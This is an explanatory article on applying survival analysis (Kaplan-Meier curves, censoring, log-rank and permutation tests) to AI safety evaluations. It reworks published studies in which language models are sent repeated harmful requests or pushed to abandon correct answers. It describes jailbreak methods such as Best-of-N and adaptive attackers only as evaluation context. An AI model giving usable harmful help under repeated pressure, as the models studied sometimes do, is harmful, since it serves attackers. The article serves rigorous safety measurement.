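# Comparing how long AI models resist failure: pre-registration, log-rank tests and correction for multiple comparisons

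## Why the time of a failure matters, and what a test can say about it

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Medical researchers apply it to the time until a patient dies or relapses, engineers to the time until a part breaks. A few researchers have recently applied it to language models, where the event is a failure under pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, count the turns until a model abandons a correct answer, and Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, counts the attempts until a model complies with a harmful request. To conclude from such counts that one model holds out longer than another, researchers need a way to summarise the times and a test of whether chance could explain the difference. It also helps to choose the test before seeing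 the times.

Suppose evaluators send 100 harmful requests to each of two models and repeat each request up to ten times, stopping at the first answer that breaks the rules. Both models fail on 60 requests, but Model A always fails on the first attempt and Model B always fails on the ninth. The attack success rate, the share of requests on which a model fails within ten attempts, is 60% for both.

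If the evaluators had stopped after five attempts, they would have reported 60% for model A and 0% for model B. The tie therefore depends on where they stopped, and a reader can't tell that from the rate alone. How much the difference matters depends on the setting. An operator who blocks an account after three refused requests is far safer with model B, but eight extra attempts add little protection against an attacker who can retry all night for free.

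### Times, horizons and unfinished runs

The *time to failure* is the number of attempts, turns or steps until a model first does what the evaluation counts as a failure. The *horizon* is the largest number of attempts or turns that the evaluation allows (ten, in the example above). A run that ends without a failure is *censored*, meaning that its time to failure exceeds the time observed by an unknown amount. Most censored runs reached the horizon, but others stopped early because a server timed out or the budget ran out.

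Ordinary averages don't work here because some runs are censored. The average over the failures alone is 1 attempt for model A and 9 for model B, but it is also 1 for a model C that fails at the first attempt on one request out of 100 and resists the other 99 to the end. Entering "10" for every run that reached the horizon is no better, because that number understates the true time to failure by an unknown amount.

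Survival analysis works with two related quantities instead. The *survival curve*, $S(t)$, is the share of runs still without failure after attempt $t$. The *hazard*, $h(t)$, is the probability of failing at attempt $t$ among runs that have not failed before it. When time comes in whole attempts or turns, each determines the other:

$$S(t) = (1-h(1)) \times (1-h(2)) \times \dots \times (1-h(t))$$

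To be free of failure after three turns, a conversation has to get through turn 1, then turn 2, then turn 3. Model A has a hazard of 0.6 at the first attempt and zero afterwards, so its survival curve drops to 0.4 at the first attempt and stays there. Model B has a hazard of zero for the first eight attempts and 0.6 at the ninth, so its curve stays at 1.0 for eight attempts and then drops to 0.4. The attack success rate depends only on the height of the curve at the horizon, so it doesn't show when the failures happened.

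### A survival curve worked by hand

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) set out what is still the standard way to estimate a survival curve when some observations are incomplete. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018) reports that Kaplan had been working on the lifetimes of vacuum tubes in undersea telephone cables, while Meier had started from a paper on the duration of cancer. The "death" in their method can be any event, and the arithmetic is no more advanced than multiplication.

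In an example with ten conversations and a horizon of five turns, one conversation fails at turn 1. A technical error ends another after turn 2, before it has failed. Two fail at turn 3, and the remaining six reach turn 5 without failing.

| Turn | Conversations at risk | Failures | Estimated hazard | Survival curve after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
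| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2/8 | 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.675 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |

All the work is in the "at risk" column. The lost conversation counts among the conversations at risk for the two turns that it completed, and from turn 3 on it drops out of the denominator. The curve moves only when a failure occurs. (For a second worked case, Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020), in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, give a medical table that also starts from ten participants and 0.9.)

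Stalpers and Kaplan note that removing incomplete cases makes the survival figure too low, and assuming that they all survived makes it too high. Dropping the lost conversation leaves nine, of which six reached the horizon, giving 6/9, or 0.667. This ignores the two turns that the lost conversation survived. Counting it as a success gives 7/10, or 0.70, but assumes that it survived three more turns, which nobody saw. The Kaplan-Meier estimate in effect gives it the same chance as the others of getting from turn 2 to turn 5, which was 6/8, or 0.75. Adding this 0.75 to the six survivors and dividing by ten gives 0.675 again.

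The three figures hardly differ when only one conversation is lost. If the error had ended four conversations after turn 2, with the same three failures, the estimate would be 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54, compared with 0.50 if the lost conversations were dropped and 0.70 if they were counted as successes. Kaplan and Meier give a more extreme example with two batches of items. Of 100 items tested for two years, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. Of 1,000 items tested for only one year, 750 fail. Ignoring the 250 items whose test ended at one year gives a two-year survival of 15/850, or 0.018, which they call "an absurd result". Their own method multiplies first-year survival in both batches combined (280/1,100) by second-year survival in the batch tested for two years (15/30), which gives 0.127.

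The opposite mistake is to count every patient still alive as a survivor, however short the follow-up. In 1894 the surgeon William Halsted reported on his first fifty breast cancer operations. Nineteen of the patients had died, which gives a crude survival rate of 62%, but he had operated on some of the others only recently. Stalpers and Kaplan applied the Kaplan-Meier method to the same case histories and found that only 41% survived more than three years.

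When every run either fails or reaches a common horizon, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is just the observed share of runs that have not yet failed, and at the horizon it equals one minus the attack success rate. The curve is still worth drawing because it shows when failures happened. The estimator makes a difference when some runs crash or have a shorter horizon than others.

The recorded time of a loss can also change the estimate. When a failure and a loss have the same recorded time, Kaplan and Meier count the failure first, so a run lost at turn 3 is still at risk during turn 3. In the example, recording the technical error as "after turn 3" would put nine conversations at risk at that turn and give 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.70 instead of 0.675.

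The method also assumes that runs that drop out are as likely to fail later as runs that stay in. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, call such censoring "noninformative" and warn that the standard methods are not valid without it. Random server timeouts fit this assumption, but a content filter that ends conversations just as the model starts to comply violates it, because the filter removes runs that were about to fail and leaves the curve too high. (Topol calls censoring at the horizon "informative" because a run without a failure is evidence of robustness. That is true, but statisticians use the term for the harmful case.) Kaplan and Meier show that the times and failure labels alone cannot reveal the problem, since a model with independent losses can always reproduce them. The evaluator needs other information, such as a log of why each run stopped.

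The curve ends at the horizon, turn 5, so the ten conversations give no estimate for turn 6. They also give no median time to failure, because the curve never falls to 0.5. We can report only that the estimated median is later than turn 5.

Ten conversations are too few for a precise estimate. Kaplan and Meier give a formula for the variance of the estimate, which is the squared height of the curve times the sum, over the failure times, of $d/(n(n-d))$, where $d$ is the number of failures at that time and $n$ is the number of runs at risk. Here that is $0.675^2 \times (1/90 + 2/48)$, or about 0.024, so the standard error, its square root, is about 0.155. A rough 95% confidence interval (a range computed so that, over many valid repetitions, 95% of such ranges contain the true value) extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.37 to 0.98. If a second model scored 0.5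 or 0.9 on the same ten conversations, it would be hard to tell whether the models differ.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference. When comparing two models, the null hypothesis is that they have the same survival curve. The test measures how far the data are from what we would expect if the null hypothesis were true. The *p-value* is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true.

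Suppose two models get five runs each, and the weaker model's runs fail at attempts 1 to 5 while the stronger model's fail at attempts 6 to 10. If the models shared one survival curve and the runs were independent, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten failure times to one model would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the models completely, because either model could be the one that fails early, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The log-rank test, the usual test for survival curves, uses a more refined measure of how far apart the models are and can handle censored runs, but its p-value has the same meaning.

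The calculation that gave 0.008 assumed that the models are equally robust, so 0.008 is not the probability that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misreadings of this kind and put this one first. They also stress that a small p-value suggests at least one of the test's assumptions is wrong, and the null hypothesis is only one of those assumptions. The 0.008 would be incorrect if the ten runs had not been independent, or if someone had picked this comparison out of twenty because it looked striking.

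Researchers commonly declare a difference when the p-value is at or below a cut-off, most often 0.05, which they are supposed to fix in advance. A *false positive* is a declared difference where none exists. If the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold, a cut-off of 0.05 gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. That limit applies to a single test, so an evaluation that compares many pairs of models is likely to produce more false positives in total.

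*Power* is the probability, before the study, that the test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If the toy case had only three runs per model, there would be 20 ways to assign the labels, and even complete separation would give p = 2/20 = 0.10. No outcome could reach 0.05, so the power would be zero and the result would be "no significant difference" for any two models. Real evaluations are rarely that bad, but a large p-value from a small study is still weak evidence that two models are equal, because the study may have had little power to detect a difference.

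Two studies of the same real difference can easily disagree, even with decent power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if each study has 80% power, both will detect the difference at most 64% of the time, and in about a third of cases only one will. Readers tend to mistake that for a conflict. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. In another of their examples, two trials have the same observed difference of 3 units, but their standard errors of 2 and 1 give p-values of 0.13 and 0.003. With enough runs, even a trivial gap between two models will give a tiny p-value, so a report should include the estimated difference and its interval alongside the p-value.

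### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

All these error rates assume that the researchers did not use the data to choose the test. An analysis is *confirmatory* if the researchers fixed the hypothesis and the method before they saw the outcomes, and *exploratory* if they chose either one afterwards. An evaluator who plots the survival curves of two models, notices that they differ only on medical questions, and then tests the medical questions is doing exploratory work. The finding may well be right, but its p-value is calculated as if the evaluator had planned to test medical questions from the start, with no adjustment for the other subjects the evaluator could have tested instead if their curves had differed. The evaluator would need new runs to test the finding.

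Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, apply the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research to comparisons of computational methods, including machine learning, which closely resemble comparisons of language models. They consider both kinds of research necessary and see a continuum between them. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they complain that most published comparisons are exploratory and that some pass for confirmatory.

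*Pre-registration* is a time-stamped public record of the hypotheses, design and planned analysis, which researchers deposit before they see the outcomes, for instance with the Open Science Framework, a registry open to all disciplines. It is meant to stop researchers from presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as one they held all along, and from choosing an analysis for the result it gives. Lange and colleagues stress that people do the former unintentionally, through hindsight or a liking for their own theory, so good faith is not enough to prevent it. Researchers can still explore the data, and if the plan is detailed enough, a reader can compare it with the published analysis to see which parts came later. The plan should cover cases such as the lost conversation among the ten above, because an analyst who decides how to treat it after seeing the outcomes can pick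 from 0.667, 0.675 and 0.70. A plan that treats conversations lost to technical errors as censored after their last completed turn leaves only 0.675.

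## Defining the failure, the clock and the unit of comparison

Before comparing survival curves, evaluators need a rule for lost conversations. They also have to decide what counts as a failure, who judges it, what the clock counts, where to set the horizon and whether all models get the same prompts. Five recent studies made these choices very differently.

Topol repeats harmful requests, and Li and colleagues keep challenging a correct answer. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models to stay safe in long dialogues and plots survival curves of the models before and after training. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) puts language models through a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in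 LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) samples answers to the same prompt until a toxic one appears.

| Study | Material | Failure | Clock | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topol | 3 models, 60 prompts | Judge finds usable help with the harmful request | Fresh attempts | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 models, 700 questions | First wrong answer after a correct one | Turns | 8 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 base models and their trained versions, 3,227 dialogues | Safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 | Turns | 10 |
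| Bogdanov and colleagues | 8 models, 84,540 episodes | Model takes the early reward | Steps | 20 |
| Davidov and colleagues | 1 model, 99,442 prompts | Classifier's toxicity score passes 0.5 | Fresh attempts | Varies by prompt, up to 2,400 in the final test |

### What counts as a failure

Topol's judge is a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which sorts every answer into one of five levels. L1 is a full refusal. At L2 the model gives only encyclopaedic information, such as the meaning of "social engineering" when asked for a phishing email. At L3 it refuses the request but supplies steps that someone could use to carry it out. L4 is full compliance. L3 and L4 count as failures. L0 is incoherent output and counts as surviving the attempt, so a model too weak to write a usable answer will look robust. This could well happen here because the three models (Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3) have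 only three to four billion parameters each.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, GPT-5-nano scores each turn, and a dialogue fails at the first turn that scores below 2. Under the scoring instructions, a "No" with no explanation or alternative scores 0 or 1. A curt refusal therefore counts as a failure here, although it counts as survival in Topol's study. Hu and colleagues score it this way because they want models to refuse helpfully, but a reader who takes "failure" to mean "harmful answer" will misread their curves.

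They also report the estimated share of dialogues without a failure after ten turns for four different thresholds:

| Failure if the score is below | Answers that count as failures | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmful answers | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Also bare refusals scored 0 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Also bare refusals scored 1 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Anything short of an ideal answer | 0.02 | 0.42 |

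The trained model leads at every threshold, including the one that ignores curt refusals, so the ranking doesn't depend on this choice, although the height of the trained model's curve varies between 0.80 and 0.42. Comparing thresholds this way takes little extra work if the evaluator has kept the scores for every turn. Topol's runs stop at the first L3 or L4 answer, so nobody can work out afterwards when a run that ended at L3 would have reached L4. Evaluators who want to check a stricter definition have to let the runs continue. They should also name one main threshold in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever gives the best-looking gap.

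Bogdanov and colleagues need no judge, because each model must answer with one of two fixed sentences, "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Only 15 of the 84,540 episodes had no valid outcome. They still needed a rule for other answers, and they count a closing "I won" as having waited to the end.

An exactly measured event can still be ambiguous. The rules of the game allow the model to eat at any time, and some prompts tell it to play a child who craves the sweet. The odds of eating at a given step were more than eight times as high when the model played a child as when it played an adult. A model that eats in that role may simply be following its instructions, and Bogdanov and colleagues concede that the differences between personas may reflect objectives the prompt induced.

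### Judge errors over repeated attempts

A run stops at the first answer that the judge flags, so every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model never breaks the rules, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe answers. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false "failure" in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

The same judge would fail this perfect model in 15% of eight-turn conversations, 33% of twenty-step episodes and 87% of runs with a horizon of 100 attempts. In practice, errors often repeat on the same prompt, which lowers these numbers. In the extreme case, the judge only ever flags the same 2% of prompts, so 2% of runs fail at the first attempt and the curve then stays flat.

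False alarms distort a comparison even when they are equally common for both models. If two models have true hazards of 1% and 4% per attempt, a 2% false-alarm rate raises the observed hazards to about 3% and 6%, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. Unequal false-alarm rates can create a difference where none exists. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe answers and 3% of another's, then after ten attempts two perfectly safe models will appear to have failed on about 10% and 26% of prompts. This could easily happen if one model refuses in a single line and the other explains the topic while refusing, because the explanation is closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

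Missed failures usually do less harm. A judge that catches 80% of failures lowers measured hazards of 1% and 4% to 0.8% and 3.2%, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A judge that misses one failure may also well catch the next one in the same run.

Topol checked the judge on 749 cases from WildGuard, a dataset with human labels. The judge agreed with the labels in 76.5% of cases and disagreed in 17.1%. The remaining 6.4% were L2 answers, which he counts as inconclusive. He doesn't split the disagreements into false alarms and misses, although the split matters a lot for his comparison. Qwen 3 failed on 4 of the 60 prompts and Llama 3.2 on 6. If a model never failed, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per attempt would still produce four failures on average, and 1.05% would produce six. The whole difference between these two models could therefore be judge error, which someone could check by reading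 the ten flagged answers. Phi-3 Mini failed on 31 prompts, which would take a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Judge error is a less likely explanation for that result, because the same judge flagged so few answers from the other two models.

Hu and colleagues had three people annotate 200 dialogues. The judge matched the human pass-or-fail decisions in 89% of them, and the humans matched each other in 91%. These figures are reassuring about verdicts on whole dialogues, but a survival curve depends on the error rate at each turn, which they don't measure.

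The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that sent unchanged requests several times. The success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a language model, Qwen3, and 42% according to an informal manual review.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the usual practice of counting an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its samples. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each prompt instead of stopping at the first. In a time-to-failure study, evaluators could continue each run past the first flag,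 have a person or a second judge check the flagged answers, and record the time of the first confirmed failure.

### What the clock counts, and where the horizon lies

Each of Topol's attempts opens a fresh conversation and sends exactly the same words. Nothing carries over, so as long as the settings stay the same, every attempt on a given prompt has the same probability of failure, $p$. The time to failure $T$ then follows a geometric distribution, the distribution of the number of coin tosses until the first head:

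$$P(T = t) = (1-p)^{t-1}\,p$$

The attempts differ only because the model samples its words at random, and evaluators control that randomness through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, ten attempts would give nearly the same answer, so a run would either fail on the first attempt or almost never. The definition of the clock should therefore include the sampling settings.

A turn in a conversation is a different unit because its input includes the model's earlier answers and the pressure changes from turn to turn. Li and colleagues use eight kinds of follow-up, including misleading claims, emotional appeals and appeals to expert opinion. If many models give way at turn 5, the cause may be the four earlier turns or a strong fifth prompt. The comparison between models can still be fair if they all get the same prompts in the same order, or in orders the evaluator draws at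 random. Li and colleagues use the same templates for all nine models.

An adaptive attacker writes each prompt in response to the model's last answer. Hu and colleagues use one during training. If an evaluation used one, the models would no longer all face the same prompts, and the time to failure would depend on the attacker as much as on the model.

Ten fresh attempts and ten turns of one conversation are different tests, and results from one can't be converted into results for the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The best unit depends on the threat. Fresh attempts suit an attacker who keeps opening new chats, and turns suit a user who argues with the model for an hour.

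The horizon has to be long enough for failures to happen. Davidov and colleagues describe a prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in a million samples, tested with a budget of ten attempts. The chance of seeing a failure is about 1 in 100,000, and the median time to failure is roughly 693,000 attempts. A second model that fails a hundred times as often on such prompts would survive ten attempts 99.9% of the time. With 60 prompts, both models would very likely produce the same flat survival curve, and no statistical test could tell them apart.

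Even a large budget can be too small to reveal rare failures. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million answers, using a small Llama model with one billion parameters to keep the cost down. In the final test they drew at most 2,400 answers per prompt, which gives a one-in-a-million failure only a 0.24% chance of appearing. They therefore predict a lower bound on the time to failure for each prompt, rather than estimate the time itself. They calibrate the bound so that the true time reaches or exceeds it for about 90% of new prompts. This is a forecast about prompts, so it can't replace a test between models. Evaluators who want to compare models with such rare failures need harder prompts or a far larger budget.

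Judge errors matter more over a long horizon. Davidov and colleagues treat the labels of an automatic toxicity classifier as the truth, because nobody could annotate millions of answers by hand, and they acknowledge that this may introduce errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, a perfectly safe prompt would have a 91% chance of being recorded as a failure at least once in 2,400 attempts.

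### Runs that end before the horizon

Every run in Topol's study ends either in a failure or at the tenth attempt. Runs are censored only at that limit, which is the same for every model, so censoring can't bias the comparison towards any of them.

The dialogues in *SaFeR-Steer* have scripts of different lengths, and just over half have six turns or fewer. A six-turn dialogue without a failure is no longer counted as at risk after turn 6, so after that the curve is estimated only from longer scripts. Script length doesn't depend on which model is answering, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the height of the curve at turn 10 is still based on the assumption that the short dialogues would have become as dangerous as the long ones if they had continued.

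Censoring is a more serious problem when the model's own behaviour affects which runs end early. For example, a model that writes long answers reaches its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, in fewer turns. Suppose two models differ only in the length of their answers, and each would fail at turn 6 in 50 of 100 conversations and never fail in the other 50. The concise model completes every conversation, so its Kaplan-Meier estimate falls to 0.5. The wordy model writes its longest answers in the 50 conversations that are going wrong, and these reach the context limit after turn 5, before the failure can occur. The other 50 continue without a failure, so the wordy model's estimate stays at 1.0 and it appears far more robust than the concise model, although the two are equally robust.

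Timeouts can do the same if a model takes longest to answer when it complies. A provider may also refuse to run certain prompts. A comparison of finished products could reasonably count such a block as a refusal, since the user gets no harmful answer, but a blocked prompt gives no information about the underlying model. If the provider mainly blocks the most dangerous requests, leaving them out makes its model look better than it is.

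Evaluators can prevent the first of these problems by capping the length of answers so that no model can reach the context limit before the horizon. For runs that are still lost, they can compute two extreme curves, one assuming that every lost run fails at the next turn and the other that every lost run reaches the horizon. For the wordy model, these curves end at 0.5 and 1.0, so the data can't support a ranking. To test a claimed advantage, evaluators should compare the worst case for the apparently stronger model with the best case for the weaker one. If the stronger model still leads, the lost runs can't explain its advantage.

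Evaluators can cause the same problem themselves. If they save money by giving up on a prompt after five refusals, they remove the safest runs and the survival curve ends up too low. Davidov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for a given prompt, the number of samples planned does not depend on how soon the prompt would fail. They allow a different budget for each prompt if it is set before sampling begins, but their analysis must then weight the results to compensate. Using the same horizon for all prompts and models avoids the need for weighting.

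### Questions that drop out before the clock starts

Li and colleagues keep only conversations in which the model's first answer is correct. This makes sense for their question, because a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. But the nine models don't all answer the same questions correctly, so each model's survival curve is based on a different subset of the 700 questions.

Suppose that 400 of the questions are easy and 300 are hard, and that two models are equally likely to abandon a correct answer within eight turns. Both do so on 30% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. Model A starts with correct answers to all the easy questions and 200 hard ones, while Model B starts with correct answers to all the easy questions but only 50 hard ones.

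| | Easy questions kept | Hard questions kept | Abandoned answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 200 | 120 + 140 = 260 of 600 | 43% |
| Model B | 400 | 50 | 120 + 35 = 155 of 450 | 34% |

Model A looks less robust only because it answered more hard questions correctly. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if a model's confidence is unusually high on the extra questions it answers correctly.

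The most direct remedy is to compare two models only on the questions that both answered correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it describes a smaller and probably easier set of questions. With nine models, the set that all of them answered correctly may be small, and if each pair gets its own set, the results for different pairs no longer refer to the same questions. Li and colleagues include subject and four levels of difficulty in their statistical models, which removes part of the bias. Questions within a level still vary, however. (Their main interest is in what makes conversations fail, and the selection matters less for that than it would for a ranking.)

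Another option is to keep all 700 questions and count a wrong first answer as a failure at turn 0. The models are then compared on the same questions, but the result combines how much a model knows with how long it sticks to a correct answer. Evaluators have to decide which of the two they want to measure.

A similar bias can arise when evaluators choose prompts because they worked against a particular model. Hu and colleagues keep the strongest attack dialogues for training only if they succeed against one fixed target model. In a benchmark, the same filter would put that model at a disadvantage against every model not used in the selection.

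### Prompts, runs and pairs

The number of runs in a study is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains. The 84,540 episodes of Bogdanov and colleagues come from eight models under 64 conditions each, or about 165 episodes for each of the 512 combinations. Each model saw 64 versions of one prompt, and episodes with the same version differed only through random sampling and, in half of the conditions, news of what other agents did. More episodes give a more precise failure rate for each version, but they can't show how the models would behave in a different game.

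The paper gives an overall failure rate of 17.6%, although 14,025 failures in 84,540 episodes is 16.6%. The higher figure is probably the average of the failure rates for the 512 combinations, which counts each combination equally even though some have more episodes than others. Both figures are legitimate, but only the lower one is the share of all episodes that failed.

Repeated runs of one prompt resemble each other more than runs of different prompts do. Suppose Topol had run each of his 60 prompts ten times on a model that fails in 10% of runs. If an analyst treated the 600 runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend about 2.4 percentage points to either side. But if the model always fails on the same six prompts and never on the others, the repetitions add no information, and the margin should be about 7.6 points, as it would be for 60 runs. The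 right margin for real data is usually somewhere in between, so treating repeated runs as independent makes p-values too small. This is a problem for conclusions about harmful requests in general, though someone who cares only about these 60 prompts can learn more about them by repeating them.

Analysts handle such dependence by *clustering*, which means computing the uncertainty from the variation between groups of related observations. Choosing the right groups is the hard part. Li and colleagues cluster their 36,951 turns by conversation, which accounts for the similarity of turns within a conversation. But the same question appears in the conversations of as many as nine models, so a comparison of models should cluster by question. In the "broadcast" conditions of the marshmallow study, the models see what their peers are doing, and about 5% of those that ate the sweet cited the behaviour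 of others as their reason. The natural cluster there is the group of models that could observe each other.

When two models face the same prompts, the data are *paired*. A prompt that breaks one model is more likely to break the other, so it is best to compare the models prompt by prompt. Otherwise, variation in difficulty between prompts hides part of the difference between the models. The ordinary log-rank test, which Topol used, treats the two models' runs as separate samples. With one run per prompt, ignoring the pairing usually makes the test miss too many real differences. If prompts are run more than once, ignoring the repetition leads to too many false positives.

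Pairing also shows how few prompts a comparison can rest on. Topol's results by category show that at most two prompts broke both Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Therefore, four to six prompts broke only Llama 3.2, and two to four broke only Qwen 3. The other 50 to 54 prompts broke both models or neither, so they don't help determine which model fails on more prompts. Readers need the outcome for each prompt and model to find the exact numbers, so evaluators should store and publish the prompt identifier with every run.

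## The log-rank test, step by step

Topol compares each pair of his models with the log-rank test, once on all 60 prompts and once within each of three categories. In the General Harm category, Llama 3.2 failed on 4 of 20 prompts and Qwen 3 on none. The test gave a p-value of 0.0373, and he concludes that Qwen 3 is more resilient in this category. Anyone can redo the calculation by hand from only the number of runs at risk and the number of failures at each attempt. The arithmetic is right, but four failures are too few to support the conclusion.

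### Observed and expected failures

The log-rank test compares the number of failures a model had with the number it would have had, on average, if both models shared one survival curve. Peto, Pike and colleagues explain the idea to doctors with a simple case in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1977). On a given day of a trial, 60 patients on treatment A and 40 on treatment B are still under observation, and two of the 100 die. If the treatments are equally good, each patient was equally likely to be one of the two who died, so on average 60% of the deaths, or 1.2, should be on treatment A. The calculation uses the number of patients still at risk on each treatment, not the number who started.

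For two models, we draw up a small table at every attempt where at least one run fails:

| | Failed at this attempt | Did not fail | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $d_A$ | $n_A - d_A$ | $n_A$ |
| Model B | $d_B$ | $n_B - d_B$ | $n_B$ |
| Both | $d$ | $n - d$ | $n$ |

If the models have the same hazard at this attempt, the $d$ failures are a random draw from the $n$ runs at risk. It's like drawing $d$ marbles without replacement from a bag of $n$ marbles, of which $n_A$ are red. The number of red marbles in such a draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, from which *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data* also derives the test. Its mean and variance give the expected failures of model A and the random variation around them:

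$$E = d\,\frac{n_A}{n}, \qquad V = d\,\frac{n_A}{n}\,\frac{n_B}{n}\,\frac{n-d}{n-1}$$

The last step is to add up the differences between observed and expected failures over all failure times, square the sum, and divide by the summed variances:

$$X^2 = \frac{\left(\sum (d_A - E)\right)^2}{\sum V}$$

We can add the variances because each expectation already accounts for everything that happened at earlier attempts. If the models share one curve and there are enough failures, the summed difference divided by its standard deviation is roughly standard normal. Its square then roughly follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 with a probability of 5%. There is one degree of freedom because model B's difference is always the negative of model A's, so the result is the same whichever model we call A.

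Nathan Mantel proposed the test in 1966, and Richard and Julian Peto named it the log-rank test in 1972. Readers don't need to know what logarithms have to do with it. Peto and colleagues trace the name to "obscure mathematical considerations" and add that "it's just a name". Some papers and programs call it the Mantel-Haenszel or Mantel-Cox test.

### Ties, and what the times add

Take again the two models that each fail on 60 of 100 requests, model A always at the first attempt and model B always at the ninth. At the first attempt all 200 runs are at risk and 60 fail, so we expect 30 failures from model A, with a variance of 10.55. At the ninth attempt, 40 runs of model A and 100 of model B are left. Another 60 fail, of which we expect 17.14 from model A, with a variance of 7.05. In total, model A had 60 failures against an expected 47.14. The statistic is $12.86^2/17.60$, or 9.39, and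 the p-value is about 0.002, although the attack success rates are equal. (The calculation treats the two sets of runs as separate samples.)

In this example, two attempts each have 60 tied failures. Medical data recorded in days have few such ties, but they are unavoidable when time is measured in ten attempts or eight turns. The factor $(n-d)/(n-1)$ in the variance accounts for them. It equals 1 for a single failure and shrinks as more runs fail together, because a draw without replacement varies less when it takes a large share of the runs. Without the factor, the statistic in the example would be 6.07 instead of 9.39.

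Ties therefore need no special treatment as long as the software uses the full formula. Evaluators shouldn't break ties, for instance by letting the order of rows in a file decide which of two runs failed first, because that adds an order nobody observed and can change the result. If all failures happen at the same attempt, there is only one table, and the log-rank test becomes an ordinary comparison of two failure rates.

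### Llama 3.2 against Qwen 3

Topol reports the number of failures in each category, the median time to failure and the height of the curve after five and ten attempts, but not the attempt at which each run failed. The times below are a reconstruction from that summary. Llama 3.2's curve for General Harm stands at 0.80 after five attempts and is still there after ten, so all four failures happened within the first five attempts. Two failures at the first attempt, one at the second and one at the fourth fit the figures:

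| Attempt | Llama 3.2 at risk | Qwen 3 at risk | Failures (all Llama 3.2) | Expected for Llama 3.2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 × 20/40 = 1.000 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 18/38 = 0.474 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 1 | 17/37 = 0.459 | 0.248 |
| Total | | | 4 | 1.933 | 0.985 |

Llama 3.2 had 4 failures against an expected 1.933, a difference of 2.067. The statistic is

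$$X^2 = \frac{2.067^2}{0.985} = 4.338$$

which is exactly the published value, and the chi-square distribution gives the published p-value of 0.0373.

A matching statistic doesn't prove that the reconstruction is right. Only the order of the failures affects the result, and three failures together followed by a single one would also give 4.338 after rounding. But failures at attempts 1, 1, 2 and 4 also reproduce Topol's statistic for the two models on all 60 prompts, 0.491, when we combine them with failure times that fit his figures for the other two categories. None of the three-then-one patterns that fit his medians does so. The run-level records would show the actual order, and they may be in the public repository that Topol links for his code and materials. The order barely changes the statistic, which always lies between 4.328 and 4.338.

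That narrow range also means that the failure times barely affect the result, which depends almost entirely on the count of four failures against zero. If a second reader judged one of the four flagged answers harmless, and that run then reached the horizon, the statistic would drop to about 3.16 and the p-value would rise to 0.075, so the result would no longer be significant.

### When four failures are too few

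The chi-square distribution is an approximation that works only if many failures contribute to the sum. For a small study, we can instead use a *permutation test*, which counts relabellings as in the earlier example with five runs per model. It computes the statistic for every way of labelling 20 of the 40 runs "Llama 3.2" and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

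Here the count is easy. Only relabellings that put all four failures on the same model are as extreme as the data, and the probability of that is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{4}}{\binom{40}{4}} = 2 \times \frac{4{,}845}{91{,}390} \approx 0.106$$

The factor of 2 is there because Qwen 3 could have had all the failures instead. The exact p-value is therefore almost three times the published one and well above 0.05.

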